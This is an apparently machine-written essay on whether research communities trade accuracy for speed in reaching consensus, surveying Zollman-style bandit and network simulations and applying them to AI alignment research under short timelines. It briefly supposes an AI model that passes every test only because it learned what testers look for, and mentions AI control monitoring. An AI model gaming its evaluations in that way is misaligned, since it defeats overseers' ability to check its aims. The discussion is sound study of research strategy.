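# Speed versus accuracy of scientific consensus under short AI timelines

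## Why a research community may have to choose between agreeing soon and agreeing correctly

A research community reaches consensus when nearly all its members accept and work on the same answer to a question. In many of the mathematical models and computer simulations that economists and philosophers have used to study this process, researchers who see all of each other's results agree sooner but settle on the wrong answer more often. Most sciences can tolerate this tradeoff because a field that agrees too early can usually reopen the question, and one that agrees late often loses little besides time. Research on the safety of advanced AI may have less time to correct a wrong answer or wait for agreement. Some researchers in the field expect that within years AI systems will change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and they want to know beforehand how to make such systems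 do what people intend.

Accuracy and speed describe how well a research community does. Accuracy is the probability that the consensus it reaches is correct. Speed is how quickly it reaches consensus, measured in rounds in models and in months or years in practice.

### How beliefs steer experiments

In most experimental research, researchers' beliefs affect what evidence they collect, because they choose which experiments to run and tend to choose the ones they expect to succeed. A doctor who thinks a drug is useless does not prescribe it, and so collects no further evidence about it.

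*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example of what can go wrong. Four medical researchers, A to D, study a disease that has an old, well-understood treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. More work on the old treatment can reduce its side effects but provides no evidence about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

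Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, each with a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The four researchers pool their results and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favour the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again. No further results can then correct the two misleading ones, and the community permanently loses the better treatment. Two independent trials will both mislead in this way 16 times in 100.

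If D had not heard of C's result, her own disappointing trial would have lowered her confidence only to about 0.56. She would then have run a second trial, which might have shown that the first was a fluke.

Nobody in the example reasons badly. Zollman attributes the loss to the fact that the researchers must actively gather their evidence and that work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. An abandoned approach can still recover if the second condition doesn't hold, for example because trials of the old treatment also reveal something about the mechanism of the disease. He offered the example as a situation some scientists face, not as a general picture of science.

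Models of this kind are called bandit models. Researchers choose repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and learn only about the options somebody tries. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, as Zollman explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a later survey of the field. A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that pays best, but she can find out which one only by spending money on the others. Using the option that looks best so far is called exploitation, and trying the others is called exploration.

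The suspicion that more communication can hurt began with two economists, Bala and Goyal (1996). In *Learning from Neighbors*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, they proved that an infinitely large society can abandon the better option if everyone watches the same small group, a "Royal Family" whose bad luck can mislead them all. Without such a group, the society finds the better option in the long run. Zollman applied the model to small scientific communities and found in simulations that those whose members saw less of each other's work were more often right but took longer to agree.

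In bandit models, a community can be more accurate when each member sees only a few others' results (a sparse network) than when most members see each other's results (a dense network). This is called the Zollman effect. It arises because a run of misleading results stays local in a sparse network, so people elsewhere keep testing the option that those results made look bad. But good results stay local too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the danger that, where information flows slowly, most of a community may remain unaware for a long time of an important insight that a few members already have.

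The sparse network preserves transient diversity, a period in which a community keeps testing rival approaches before it settles on one. Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that a successful team keeps a varied set of solutions long enough to explore the good ones, but not so long that it fails to converge. They count sparse networks as only one way to do this, alongside noisy communication and reluctance to change one's mind. Diversity helps only on hard problems because, as Zollman notes in his survey, individuals are likely to solve easy ones by themselves.

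Philosophers like to illustrate this tradeoff with peptic ulcers, but the example is weaker than it looks. Early in the twentieth century, some researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. Research followed the acid hypothesis until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the major cause of the disease. Palmer's method could not detect spiral bacteria, so any laboratory that relied on it would have missed them too. That would have been a correlated error, a mistake that several researchers share because they have the same data, training or assumptions.

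Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, reviewed the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely given up the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had proposed the wrong microbes, others had failed to reproduce their findings, and an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion appeared to work. This conclusion contradicts the usual account, in which Palmer's study became so well known that it ended a healthy disagreement. The case is still good evidence that a field can neglect a correct hypothesis for decades, but it does little to show that too much communication was to blame. Radomski and colleagues suspect that better historical examples may be hard to find. If they are right, the argument against dense communication rests mainly on models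 and laboratory experiments.

### Transformative AI, timelines and alignment research

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, including AI that can do most research itself. The definition depends on a system's effects, not on how the system works or whether it resembles a human mind.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Two people with the same best guess can have very different timelines if one is nearly certain of that year and the other would not be surprised by a twenty-year delay. People with short timelines put much of their probability on the next few years. A person's timeline affects when they expect the deadline, the moment after which a correct answer can no longer affect the decision that called for it. The deadline may come before transformative AI arrives, when a developer commits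 to a way of training a system, or afterward, if people can still correct the system once it is running. More staff cannot always make up for a near deadline, because some research takes serial time, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems largely by reinforcing outputs that look right, rather than programming the aims in directly, so a system can learn to produce such outputs without acquiring the intended aim. Some researchers work on training methods in which people, or AI systems that follow written principles, judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the better ones. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to find out what it is computing, in the hope of spotting an unwanted aim before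 it shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to check work that is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, for example by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. AI control researchers design monitoring and restrictions to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it has the wrong aims.

In alignment, diverse exploration would mean continuing to put people and money into several approaches like these, including some that most of the field thinks are unlikely to succeed. The comparison with two medical treatments is rough, because a developer can combine interpretability with control, while the researchers in the example have to choose one treatment. A tool from one alignment approach can also produce evidence about another, so researchers might return to an approach they had abandoned. But alignment researchers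 are worse off in another respect, because their test results can be harder to interpret. In a bandit model, trial results are noisy but unbiased, and enough of them will identify the better treatment. An AI model that behaves well in every test may have the right aims, or it may only have learned what testers look for, and more tests of the same kind will not necessarily distinguish the two.

### Agreement on what is true, what to work on and what to deploy

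There is no fixed threshold for how many people must agree before there is a consensus. Dellsén writes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that a split of 51 to 49 is clearly too close, while requiring unanimity would rule out cases that nearly everyone counts, such as the reported 97 per cent agreement that humans are warming the climate. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller considers the standing of the two sides as well as their numbers. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, but the majority view is part of the institutions of medicine and the dissenters are marginal. Whether enough people agree is therefore a judgement, but what they agree about matters more for the tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

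Researchers may agree that a theory is true, or they may agree to work on it, which does not require believing it. According to Whitt, in *Theory Pursuit*, many chemists worked on developing Dalton's atomic theory through most of the nineteenth century while they hesitated or refused to accept it as true. Dellsén's notion of acceptance allows for such cases. It is a policy of treating something as true for some purpose, however likely one privately thinks it is. Scientists also sometimes believe a theory but do not work on it because they see nothing more to find.

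Agreement on what to deploy is different because people may need it before the research is settled. Doctors have to prescribe something today, and they can settle on a standard drug while a few hospitals keep testing its rival. Likewise, an AI developer about to release a system has to use some set of alignment methods, even if researchers still disagree about them. A mistaken agreement about what to deploy harms people outside the research community. Miller has warned that a scientific consensus can form prematurely and that courts and policymakers may then defer to it without good reason.

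The bandit model treats the three as one. A researcher in the model uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, and using it is also her experiment. In Zollman's example, the researchers agree on what to work on long before they are anything like convinced. D gives up on the new treatment while she still thinks it has a 46 per cent chance of being the better one. Similarly, if alignment researchers all thought one approach was slightly more likely than not to be the best, they could stop testing everything else, though hardly any of them would say the question was closed.

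Real research communities can, to some degree, separate the decision about what to deploy from the questions of what to believe and what to work on. The deadline applies first to deployment, because someone will make that decision on a particular day. Developers could in principle agree in time on what to deploy while researchers continue to disagree about what is true and divide their work accordingly. It is less clear how far this is possible in practice, because jobs, money and attention tend to follow whatever companies are using.

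### What is at stake in the choice

Suppose a developer will have to decide how to train and release a very capable system, but nobody knows exactly when. A correct consensus among alignment researchers can guide the developer if it comes before the decision, but may be useless if it comes afterwards. A wrong consensus before the decision could well be worse than none, because the developer would act on it with more confidence and fewer safeguards. If researchers are still divided when the decision is due, the developer will make it anyway, on its own judgement or under commercial pressure.

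Alignment researchers therefore have to decide how much accuracy they should give up for speed, given a timeline, and on which of the three matters they need to agree at all. The simulations alone are not enough to decide this. Zollman wrote that there is "no right answer" to whether speed or reliability matters more, since it depends on the circumstances. Smaldino and colleagues say that the value of transient diversity depends on how much a good solution matters compared with a timely decision, but they limit their own review to the quality of solutions.

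## What simulations show about the price of accuracy

Researchers can let a simulated community experiment until everyone agrees, repeat the simulation thousands of times, and count how often the consensus was right. They can then compare gains in accuracy with the extra time taken to agree. In the model that started this line of research, communities of six people gained at most about ten percentage points of accuracy from communicating less, and some took several times as long to agree. In later simulations, the gain was smaller or absent for easier questions and larger communities.

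### The four researchers again

Zollman's four researchers give up a better treatment after two disappointing trials. Each researcher's odds are the probability that the new treatment is better divided by the probability that it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies these odds by two thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6), so two multiply them by four ninths.

| Researcher | Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after both results | Probability after both results |
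|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.316 |
| D | 0.66 | 1.94 | 0.86 | 0.463 |

If C and D had not shared their results, D would have tested again, but C would still have stopped because her own result would have lowered her probability to 0.41. So by sharing in this round, the community loses D's next trial. That trial would have had a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result, which would have raised D's probability back to 0.66. A second unfavourable result would have lowered it to 0.46, the same level it reached immediately after C's report.

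The example stops there, but the same rule lets us calculate how likely researchers are to abandon the better treatment. Suppose a researcher keeps testing it until unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by k, and then gives up. The probability that she ever gives up is (2/3)^k. If all four share everything, they give up together when their pooled unfavourable results lead by two, which happens with probability 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If C and D work alone, C gives up when unfavourable results lead by one (probability 2/3) and D when they lead by two (4/9). Their results are independent, so both give up with probability 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

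Separation gives the better treatment two independent chances of surviving. But A and B then never hear of any success and keep using the old treatment forever, so the community never reaches a consensus. A sparse network is a compromise in which results reach everyone, but slowly.

### The full simulation

In Zollman's simulations the new treatment is better, but the simulated researchers do not know this. Each starts with a random probability, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round, each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better, then updates on her own results and those of her neighbours in the network. She draws no conclusions from which treatments her neighbours chose.

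Every run in the study eventually ended in one of two ways. The community failed if everyone went back to the old treatment, since no new evidence could then arrive. It succeeded if everyone put a probability above 0.9999 on the new treatment being better.

The question the researchers face is very hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model and give its settings. The old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. The researchers know that the new one's success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, and each treats 1,000 patients a round. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, write out the update for a batch in which k of n patients recover:

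P(new) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − P)/P) × ((0.5 − ε)/(0.5 + ε))^(2k − n))

Here P is the researcher's earlier probability that the new treatment is better, and ε is the difference in success rates, in this case 0.001. With these numbers, about 46 per cent of batches favour the worse treatment. The average batch is such weak evidence that a researcher who starts at even odds needs about 1,150 batches to reach a probability of 0.9999.

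Zollman compared three ways of connecting the researchers. In the cycle, they form a ring and each sees only the results of the two people beside her. The wheel adds a person in the middle who exchanges results with everyone, like the "Royal Family" in Bala and Goyal's proof. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. He ran each network 10,000 times at each of several sizes, up to about ten people. The cycle was right most often at every size, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed. Larger complete networks also succeeded sooner than smaller ones, while larger cycles and wheels took longer.

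Three networks are too few to show that the number of connections is responsible, since the wheel's connections are also distributed very unequally. Zollman therefore simulated every possible connected network of three to six people, including 112 six-person networks, again with 10,000 runs each. Density, the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure of a network. Including how tightly a person's neighbours were linked to each other improved the prediction slightly. Inequality in the number of links had no relation to success, so the trouble with the wheel seems to be how much its members see rather than the prominence of the person in the middle.

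Four of the five most accurate six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the community in two. In the five fastest, all or nearly all pairs of members were linked. Zollman's chart of speed against accuracy shows all the six-person networks with an accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9 and an average time to success between about 200 and 1,400 rounds. At some points on the chart, a small increase in accuracy takes a great deal more time. Zollman warns against taking the absolute probabilities too seriously, because they change with the success rates the modeller picks.

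Zollman also compared what happened within runs of the complete six-person network and the most accurate one. After results below expectation, about four times as many people switched treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. Both networks then have a single batch of new evidence, but people who have seen all the same results tend to have beliefs closer to 0.5, where one bad batch is enough to change a decision.

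### Where the gain disappears

Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever the difference in success rates. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. They found that the advantage of the cycle over the complete network was often too small to detect, but they never saw it reverse in this model. They got similar results with a second version that Zollman published in 2010, in which researchers can consider any success rate between 0 and 1.

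The advantage shrinks as the treatments become easier to tell apart, because fewer batches are misleading. In Zollman's setting, 46 per cent of batches are misleading. In communities of ten with batches of 1,000 patients, when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, about 25 per cent of batches were misleading and the advantage was below two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent, about 5 per cent were misleading and the advantage was gone. Larger batches also shrink the advantage, because a researcher who reconsiders after every few patients can give up on the better treatment after a short unlucky streak that would have disappeared in a bigger sample.

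The advantage also shrinks as the community grows, while the delay gets much worse. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle was right in 100 per cent and took 1,977. Choosing the cycle would avoid an error that the complete network makes about once in 114 runs, but the answer would take almost a hundred times as long.

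Most of this gap comes from how many batches reach each person. In a complete network of 100, everyone sees up to 100 batches a round, so the roughly 1,150 they need can arrive in about a dozen rounds. In the cycle, a researcher sees at most three a round and needs nearly 400 rounds even if all her neighbours test the new treatment from the start. Many do not, and testing spreads slowly around the ring.

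Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when inquiry is difficult because the options are similar, the community is small and each round brings little data. They also found that the benefit tended to be larger when communities took longer to converge. Under a deadline, a sparse network is therefore least likely to reach consensus in time on the questions where it would improve accuracy most.

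Their comparison leaves out one drawback of dense communication because everyone in the model tests whatever looks best at the moment, without planning ahead. A researcher who plans ahead may prefer to let others run the risky trials and read their results. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) studies this kind of free-riding in a two-period bandit model. More contacts make people less willing to explore, so a well-connected society can produce less new knowledge even while it spreads existing knowledge better. This loss comes from incentives and can occur without a run of bad luck. The result for inequality is also different in this model. If the average number of contacts stays the same, distributing them more unevenly encourages exploration.

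### Searching among many answers

A choice between two treatments leaves out much of what researchers do. They often have a huge number of possible answers, some of them similar, and can improve an answer step by step. Modellers represent this as a landscape in which each location is a possible answer and its height is how good that answer is. In the simplest versions, researchers see the height exactly. They go wrong by settling on a local peak, an answer that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

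David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such a search in 2007. Well-connected networks did better early on because good answers spread quickly, but poorly connected networks did better later because their members had kept looking for something better. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found the same pattern in a related model when they varied how often researchers copy their most successful neighbour. More copying brought faster gains at first but less exploration in the long run. Which network is better therefore depends on when someone has to use the answer, and an early deadline would favour the well-connected one.

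The difficulty of the search also matters. In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues used a line of possible answers with a broad hump that peaks at a score of 0.85 and a narrow spike that peaks at 0.95. Fifty researchers start at random points. At each step, a researcher who sees a neighbour with a better answer moves about halfway towards it, with a small random error. A run succeeds when a researcher lands on the part of the spike that is higher than the hump, after which the rest will eventually follow. The modellers made the question harder by narrowing the spike, and ran each network 1,000 times at each level of difficulty.

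At one moderate level of difficulty, a ring (the same network as Zollman's cycle) found the spike in 60 per cent of runs and the complete network in 18 per cent, a far larger gap than any in Zollman's model. The ring was also the slowest to reach consensus. But the gap depended heavily on the details of the setup. When Grim and colleagues moved the spike to the exact centre of the line and made it somewhat wider, the ring succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time and the complete network a little over 25 per cent, because people moving between the two sides of the hump tended to come across the spike. When they joined the ends of the line so that it had no centre, the gap was smaller, for example 80 against 48 per cent on a fairly easy question.

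On the hardest questions, the networks' results became more similar again because nearly all of the networks missed the spike. Rosenstock and colleagues had found that sparse networks help more as questions get harder, but these results suggest that this is true only up to some level of difficulty. If almost nobody can find the right answer, slow communication just delays agreement on a wrong one.

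Grim and colleagues also found that the time to consensus closely followed the average number of steps between two members of the network, but accuracy did not. They compared the ring with a "small world" network, a ring in which a few links lead to distant members instead of near ones. The two networks have the same average number of links per person and found the spike about equally often, but the small world network reached agreement considerably faster. A few long-distance links may therefore save much of the time without losing much accuracy. Zollman's chart covers networks of at most six people, which have little room for such links.

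Fazelpour and colleagues mainly study a newer form of shared influence, advice from AI tools. In their model, a research strategy consists of many yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on some of the others. When an AI tool gave everyone the same recommendation, the community benefited only if the tool's part of the problem was fairly independent of the rest and researchers used the tool in moderation. Otherwise they settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with the same kinds of problem. Recommendations that took account of each researcher's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases. So a community can lose its diversity even if its members rarely talk to one another, if they all rely on the same AI tool.

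### What people outside the community come to believe

A correct consensus among researchers is of limited use if the people who must act on it are not convinced. Ferrari and colleagues added a group of citizens to Zollman's model. The citizens run no experiments and all start out favouring the established theory, but they see every result the scientists publish. The simulations had 20 scientists and 20 citizens, and used 10,000 random networks as well as the standard ones.

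When scientists had no bias in whom they trusted, the denser networks were faster, as in Zollman's model, but they also tended to leave more scientists with the right answer, which is the opposite of the Zollman effect. Part of the reason may be that the modellers counted the share of scientists who ended up right, whereas Zollman counted communities in which everyone did. The modellers' random networks could also leave some scientists with few or no contacts. Those with none did worst, and fewer than half of them ended up right, because nothing could bring them back to the new theory once bad luck had put them off it.

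The citizens, by contrast, did better when the scientific network was sparser. When the scientists were completely isolated, all the citizens came to favour the correct theory, although most of the scientists did not. This happens because citizens in the model base their beliefs on all the published results, and isolated scientists who still believe in the new theory keep testing it whatever their colleagues find.

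The outcome changed again when Ferrari and colleagues made people in the model distrust results from scientists whose beliefs were far from their own. Communities with too few links now lacked information, and those with too many spread misleading results quickly. The best networks were moderately connected, with a clustering coefficient (a measure from 0 to 1 of how far a person's contacts are also each other's contacts) of about 0.6. They were slower than the alternatives on average, and even they rarely convinced more than half of the citizens. The citizens in the model are passive and never talk to each other, so they do not closely resemble regulators or company executives. Still, the result shows that the network that best informs researchers may not best inform the people who must decide.

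### Rounds, calendar time and failed runs

Zollman's average times cover only the runs in which the community found the better treatment. Runs that ended in the wrong consensus may have been much shorter or longer. In the landscape model of Grim and colleagues, excluding such runs reversed the trend. On two of their three landscapes, the average time to consensus across all runs fell as questions became very hard, because communities settled quickly on the second-best answer. Among only the runs that reached the best answer, the time rose with difficulty. A community that agrees quickly on a hard question may therefore have missed the best answer.

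Someone with a deadline also needs to know the probability that the community will be right by a particular round, which an average does not give. Two networks with the same average can differ widely in this probability if one has a few very long runs. A decision about what to deploy may not require every member to be 99.99 per cent sure. In a cycle of 100, most members might favour the better treatment long before round 1,977, and that could be enough. The published averages do not show how soon this happens, and calculating the chance of meeting a deadline requires the whole distribution of outcomes over time.

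A round in these models is one batch of experiments followed by one exchange of results, and it has no fixed length in calendar time. If a round takes a week, the complete network of 100 agrees in about five months and the cycle in 38 years. If it takes an hour, as it might for automated experiments, they agree in 20 hours and about 12 weeks respectively. The same accuracy could therefore come far too late in one field and with almost no delay in another. The number of rounds is also partly the modeller's choice. Rosenstock and colleagues note that researchers need roughly the same total amount of data however it is divided, so larger batches mean fewer rounds.

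In the models, reading also takes no time. A round lasts as long in a complete network of 100, where each member reads 99 reports, as it does in a cycle, where each member reads two. In practice, dense communication uses up time that people could spend on experiments, so counting rounds probably overstates the dense network's speed somewhat.

All the accuracy figures so far from the treatment model are for cases where the new treatment is better. Zollman notes that when the established treatment is better, the community is certain to settle on it, and the network affects only how long this takes. Further tests of the new treatment tend to count against it, and people give it up one after another. A sparse network then delays the right answer without making it more likely.

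This lowers the average value of sparse communication for a community that does not know whether a new method is better than the one it would replace. Suppose a sparse network is ten percentage points more accurate when the new method is better, which is about the most that Zollman's six-person networks allow. If only one new method in five is better, the average gain across all new methods is two points, but the community agrees more slowly in all five cases. In fields where most new ideas fail, sparse communication is therefore worth the delay only if the rare successes are valuable enough.

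### What the models can establish

These simulations prove that more communication does not always make a community more accurate, even if its members are honest and reason well, but they do not show how often this happens in real research. Rosenstock and colleagues describe such models as "how-potentially" stories, which point to something that might happen in real communities and so deserves a closer look. They call the match between models and real communities "loose at best", and since nobody knows which communities resemble which model, they think their findings should lower confidence that the Zollman effect is common.

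Some results hold up better than others when modellers change the assumptions. Rosenstock and colleagues found that good outcomes required a period of diverse beliefs in all the models they discuss, and they suggest that network structure may matter only when inquiry is hard. The claim that sparse networks are more accurate is less secure, because they also cite simulations in which dense networks do better, either because some participants are trying to mislead the rest or because researchers often test options they do not favour. The second case matters for policy because it means a community could share everything and still maintain rival approaches in other ways.

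Adding links to a network could also have quite different effects depending on what researchers share through them. In Zollman's model, they share only results. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates researchers who hold two rival theories at once, with separate beliefs about what each theory predicts and about which one to favour. The example is the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Half of the researchers observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and the other half observed how its mass changed. The two groups came to favour opposite theories when they told each other only what they expected under each theory, but both came to favour oxygen when they also shared how strongly they supported each one.

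Applying these simulations to alignment research would require estimates of how much the rival approaches differ in their chances of success, how many groups test them independently and how much each test reveals. Nobody has good figures for these, and the first is especially hard to estimate because the approaches must work on systems that do not exist yet. A more basic difficulty is that slow communication improves accuracy in the treatment model only because later results can correct earlier ones. Later results can correct for bad luck, but not for errors that are correlated across groups. If every group uses a test that a badly aligned system can pass, a sparse network will reach the same wrong answer as a dense one, but more slowly.

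## Ways to keep rival approaches alive without cutting communication

A sparse communication network protects a neglected approach by stopping unfavourable results about it from spreading, but it also delays favourable ones. Stubbornness and confirmation bias can protect such an approach too, by making researchers respond less to what they hear, and they delay agreement much as a sparse network does. Other methods let every result circulate and ensure that somebody keeps testing the less favoured option. These usually take little extra time, but they require somebody to do work that looks likely to fail.

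Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared the effects of network density, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods and weak ties. They found that cutting connections was not the only way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources.

### Testing the option that looks worse

Researchers in Zollman's original model always use the treatment they think is better. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated researchers who sometimes try the other one. Each researcher usually chooses the treatment with the better average result so far, in her own trials and those she has heard about. With a small fixed probability, her exploration rate, she tries the other treatment.

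Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with groups of eight researchers, connected in either a ring or a complete network. The worse option always yields 0. The better one yields 1 on average but varies so much that about 46 per cent of single trials yield less than 0. The ring scored higher at an exploration rate of 5 per cent, as the Zollman effect would suggest, but the complete network scored higher at 35 per cent.

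Exploration lets a community recover from a mistake, and a dense network spreads the results of that exploration to more researchers. Suppose all eight researchers favour the worse option. At an exploration rate of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them tries the better option in a given round is 34 per cent, and in the complete network everyone sees the result. In the ring, each researcher sees only her own trials and those of two neighbours, so her chance of seeing such a result is 14 per cent. At an exploration rate of 35 per cent, the chance rises to 97 per cent in the complete network and 73 per cent in the ring.

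Success in this model is the average payoff over all rounds, so a community that finds the better option late scores worse than one that finds it early. The complete network's lead at high exploration rates therefore reflects speed as well as accuracy. Researchers in the model never stop exploring, however, so at a rate of 35 per cent they spend more than a third of their work on the worse option even after everyone knows which is better. They could avoid much of this waste by exploring less as the evidence builds up. As with the Zollman effect, the choice of network mattered less when the better option was easier to recognise.

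Researchers left to themselves will probably explore too little, because the published result of a risky trial is a public good that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped produce it. Suppose a trial takes a researcher three months that she could have spent on safer work, and its result saves eight researchers, including her, one month each on average. The community saves eight months in return for three months of work. But she saves only one month herself, so if she and the other seven each consider only their own work, they will all wait for someone else to run the trial.

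*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) reports that Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that science has this free-rider problem. The paper also mentions peer review and severe competition for academic jobs among the possible reasons for scientists' caution. People with more contacts are more tempted to free-ride, so the networks that make the best use of exploration may also discourage it.

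Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, has a grant programme for high-risk, high-reward research.

### Asking for more evidence before giving up

A community can also agree not to drop an option until the evidence against it is strong. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend this over reducing communication because it lets researchers use all the available data.

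A stricter standard would make the four medical researchers in Zollman's example less likely to drop a better treatment, but slower to drop a worse one. Suppose they share everything and give up on the new treatment once unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by k, the required lead. If the treatment is better, they wrongly drop it with probability (2/3)^k, as before. If it is worse, 60 per cent of trials come out against it, so the lead grows by 0.2 per trial on average and they need about 5k trials to drop it.

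| Required lead | Chance of dropping a better treatment | Average trials before dropping a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 10 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 6 | 9% | 30 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 60 |

Each further step in the standard adds the same number of trials but cuts the remaining risk of error by a third. The researchers can also run the trials in parallel, so four people can finish 30 trials in about eight rounds, while one person would need 30.

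The same method works on the much harder question in Zollman's simulations, where the success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose six fully connected researchers start at even odds and agree that all of them will test the new treatment until the odds are 100 to 1 against it or they are 99.99 per cent sure that it is better. They will wrongly drop a better treatment about 1 time in 100. On average, they will need about 190 rounds to confirm a better treatment and 96 to reject a worse one. The six-person networks in Zollman's simulations were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time and took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the agreement, because Zollman's researchers started with scattered beliefs and many were not testing the new treatment at first. Still, it suggests that a community can be fast and accurate if its members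 share everything and coordinate what they test.

Under the agreement, if the new treatment is worse, about 576,000 patients receive it before the researchers reject it, and about 576 fewer of them recover than would have on the old one. The philosophers Wu and O'Connor point out in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that medical ethics limits such testing. Under the principle of equipoise, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, and a doctor who puts the odds at 50 to 1 is no longer uncertain. Research that puts no one at risk can use stricter standards, although each researcher still has a reason to leave the unpromising tests to others.

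### Stubbornness and confirmation bias

Zollman showed in 2010 that a community also keeps testing both treatments for longer if its members start with firm opinions. Suppose two researchers both estimate a treatment's success rate at 50 per cent, but the first bases her estimate on the equivalent of four earlier trials and the second on the equivalent of 400. Both then see ten new trials, of which three succeed. The first lowers her estimate to 36 per cent, and the second lowers hers only to 49.5 per cent. The second researcher will not give up a good treatment after a short run of bad luck, but she will be just as slow to give up a bad one. When Zollman combined firm opinions with a sparse network, learning became so slow that the community was hard to distinguish from one that would never agree.

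Confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that does not, has a similar effect. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) simulates groups of 3 to 11 researchers who share all their results but do not always believe each other's. A researcher always accepts her own results. She accepts a colleague's result with probability λ^t, where λ is how likely she thought that exact result was and t is the strength of her bias. With no bias (t = 0), she accepts everything. She accepts a colleague's result that she gave a probability of 0.1 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25, and 32 per cent of the time when t is 0.5.

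Groups with more bias reached the correct consensus more often, up to the highest level tested (t = 0.75), but they took longer. Without bias, all the groups agreed within 10,000 rounds. At t = 0.5, Gabriel and O'Connor allowed 20,000 rounds, and more than 99 per cent of groups agreed in that time. At t = 0.75, they allowed 30,000 rounds, and up to 5 per cent of groups still had not agreed. These are limits on simulation length, so the average group may have agreed much sooner.

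This bias is stronger than it sounds. Each batch contains 1,000 trials, so even the most likely outcome is improbable. A researcher who is sure that a treatment works half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of about 2.5 per cent. With t at 0.5, she would ignore that unsurprising result about five times out of six. Much of the gain may therefore arise because people learn less from one another, as in a sparse network. Consistent with this, the bias helped less when Gabriel and O'Connor cut the batches to ten trials, which makes each outcome more probable, so researchers ignore fewer of them.

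Gabriel and O'Connor think that less stubbornness may be better for a group that needs a decent option to act on, while more may be better for one that wants the best long-run results. They add that anything that promotes transient diversity slows learning "almost by definition". It does delay agreement, but it doesn't always delay finding the right answer, because a community that agrees too early may never find it.

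Stubbornness can also split a community permanently. In an earlier version of Gabriel and O'Connor's model, researchers always rejected results they considered too unlikely, instead of occasionally accepting them. Some groups then formed camps that favoured different options, and no amount of shared data could reunite them. Wu and O'Connor warn that other ways of preserving diversity, including reduced communication and distrust between groups, can have the same effect if they are too strong, leaving part of the community using the worse option indefinitely. Even a temporary split may last too long if a decision is due soon.

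### Holding two theories at once

A community can keep rival theories alive without splitting into opposing camps if each member keeps both theories in view, as in Hallgren and colleagues' model of the phlogiston dispute. In one experiment with the model, the evidence favoured phlogiston for 80 rounds and then oxygen. Of the 24 researchers, 4 could see the new evidence clearly and the other 20 only faint signs of it.

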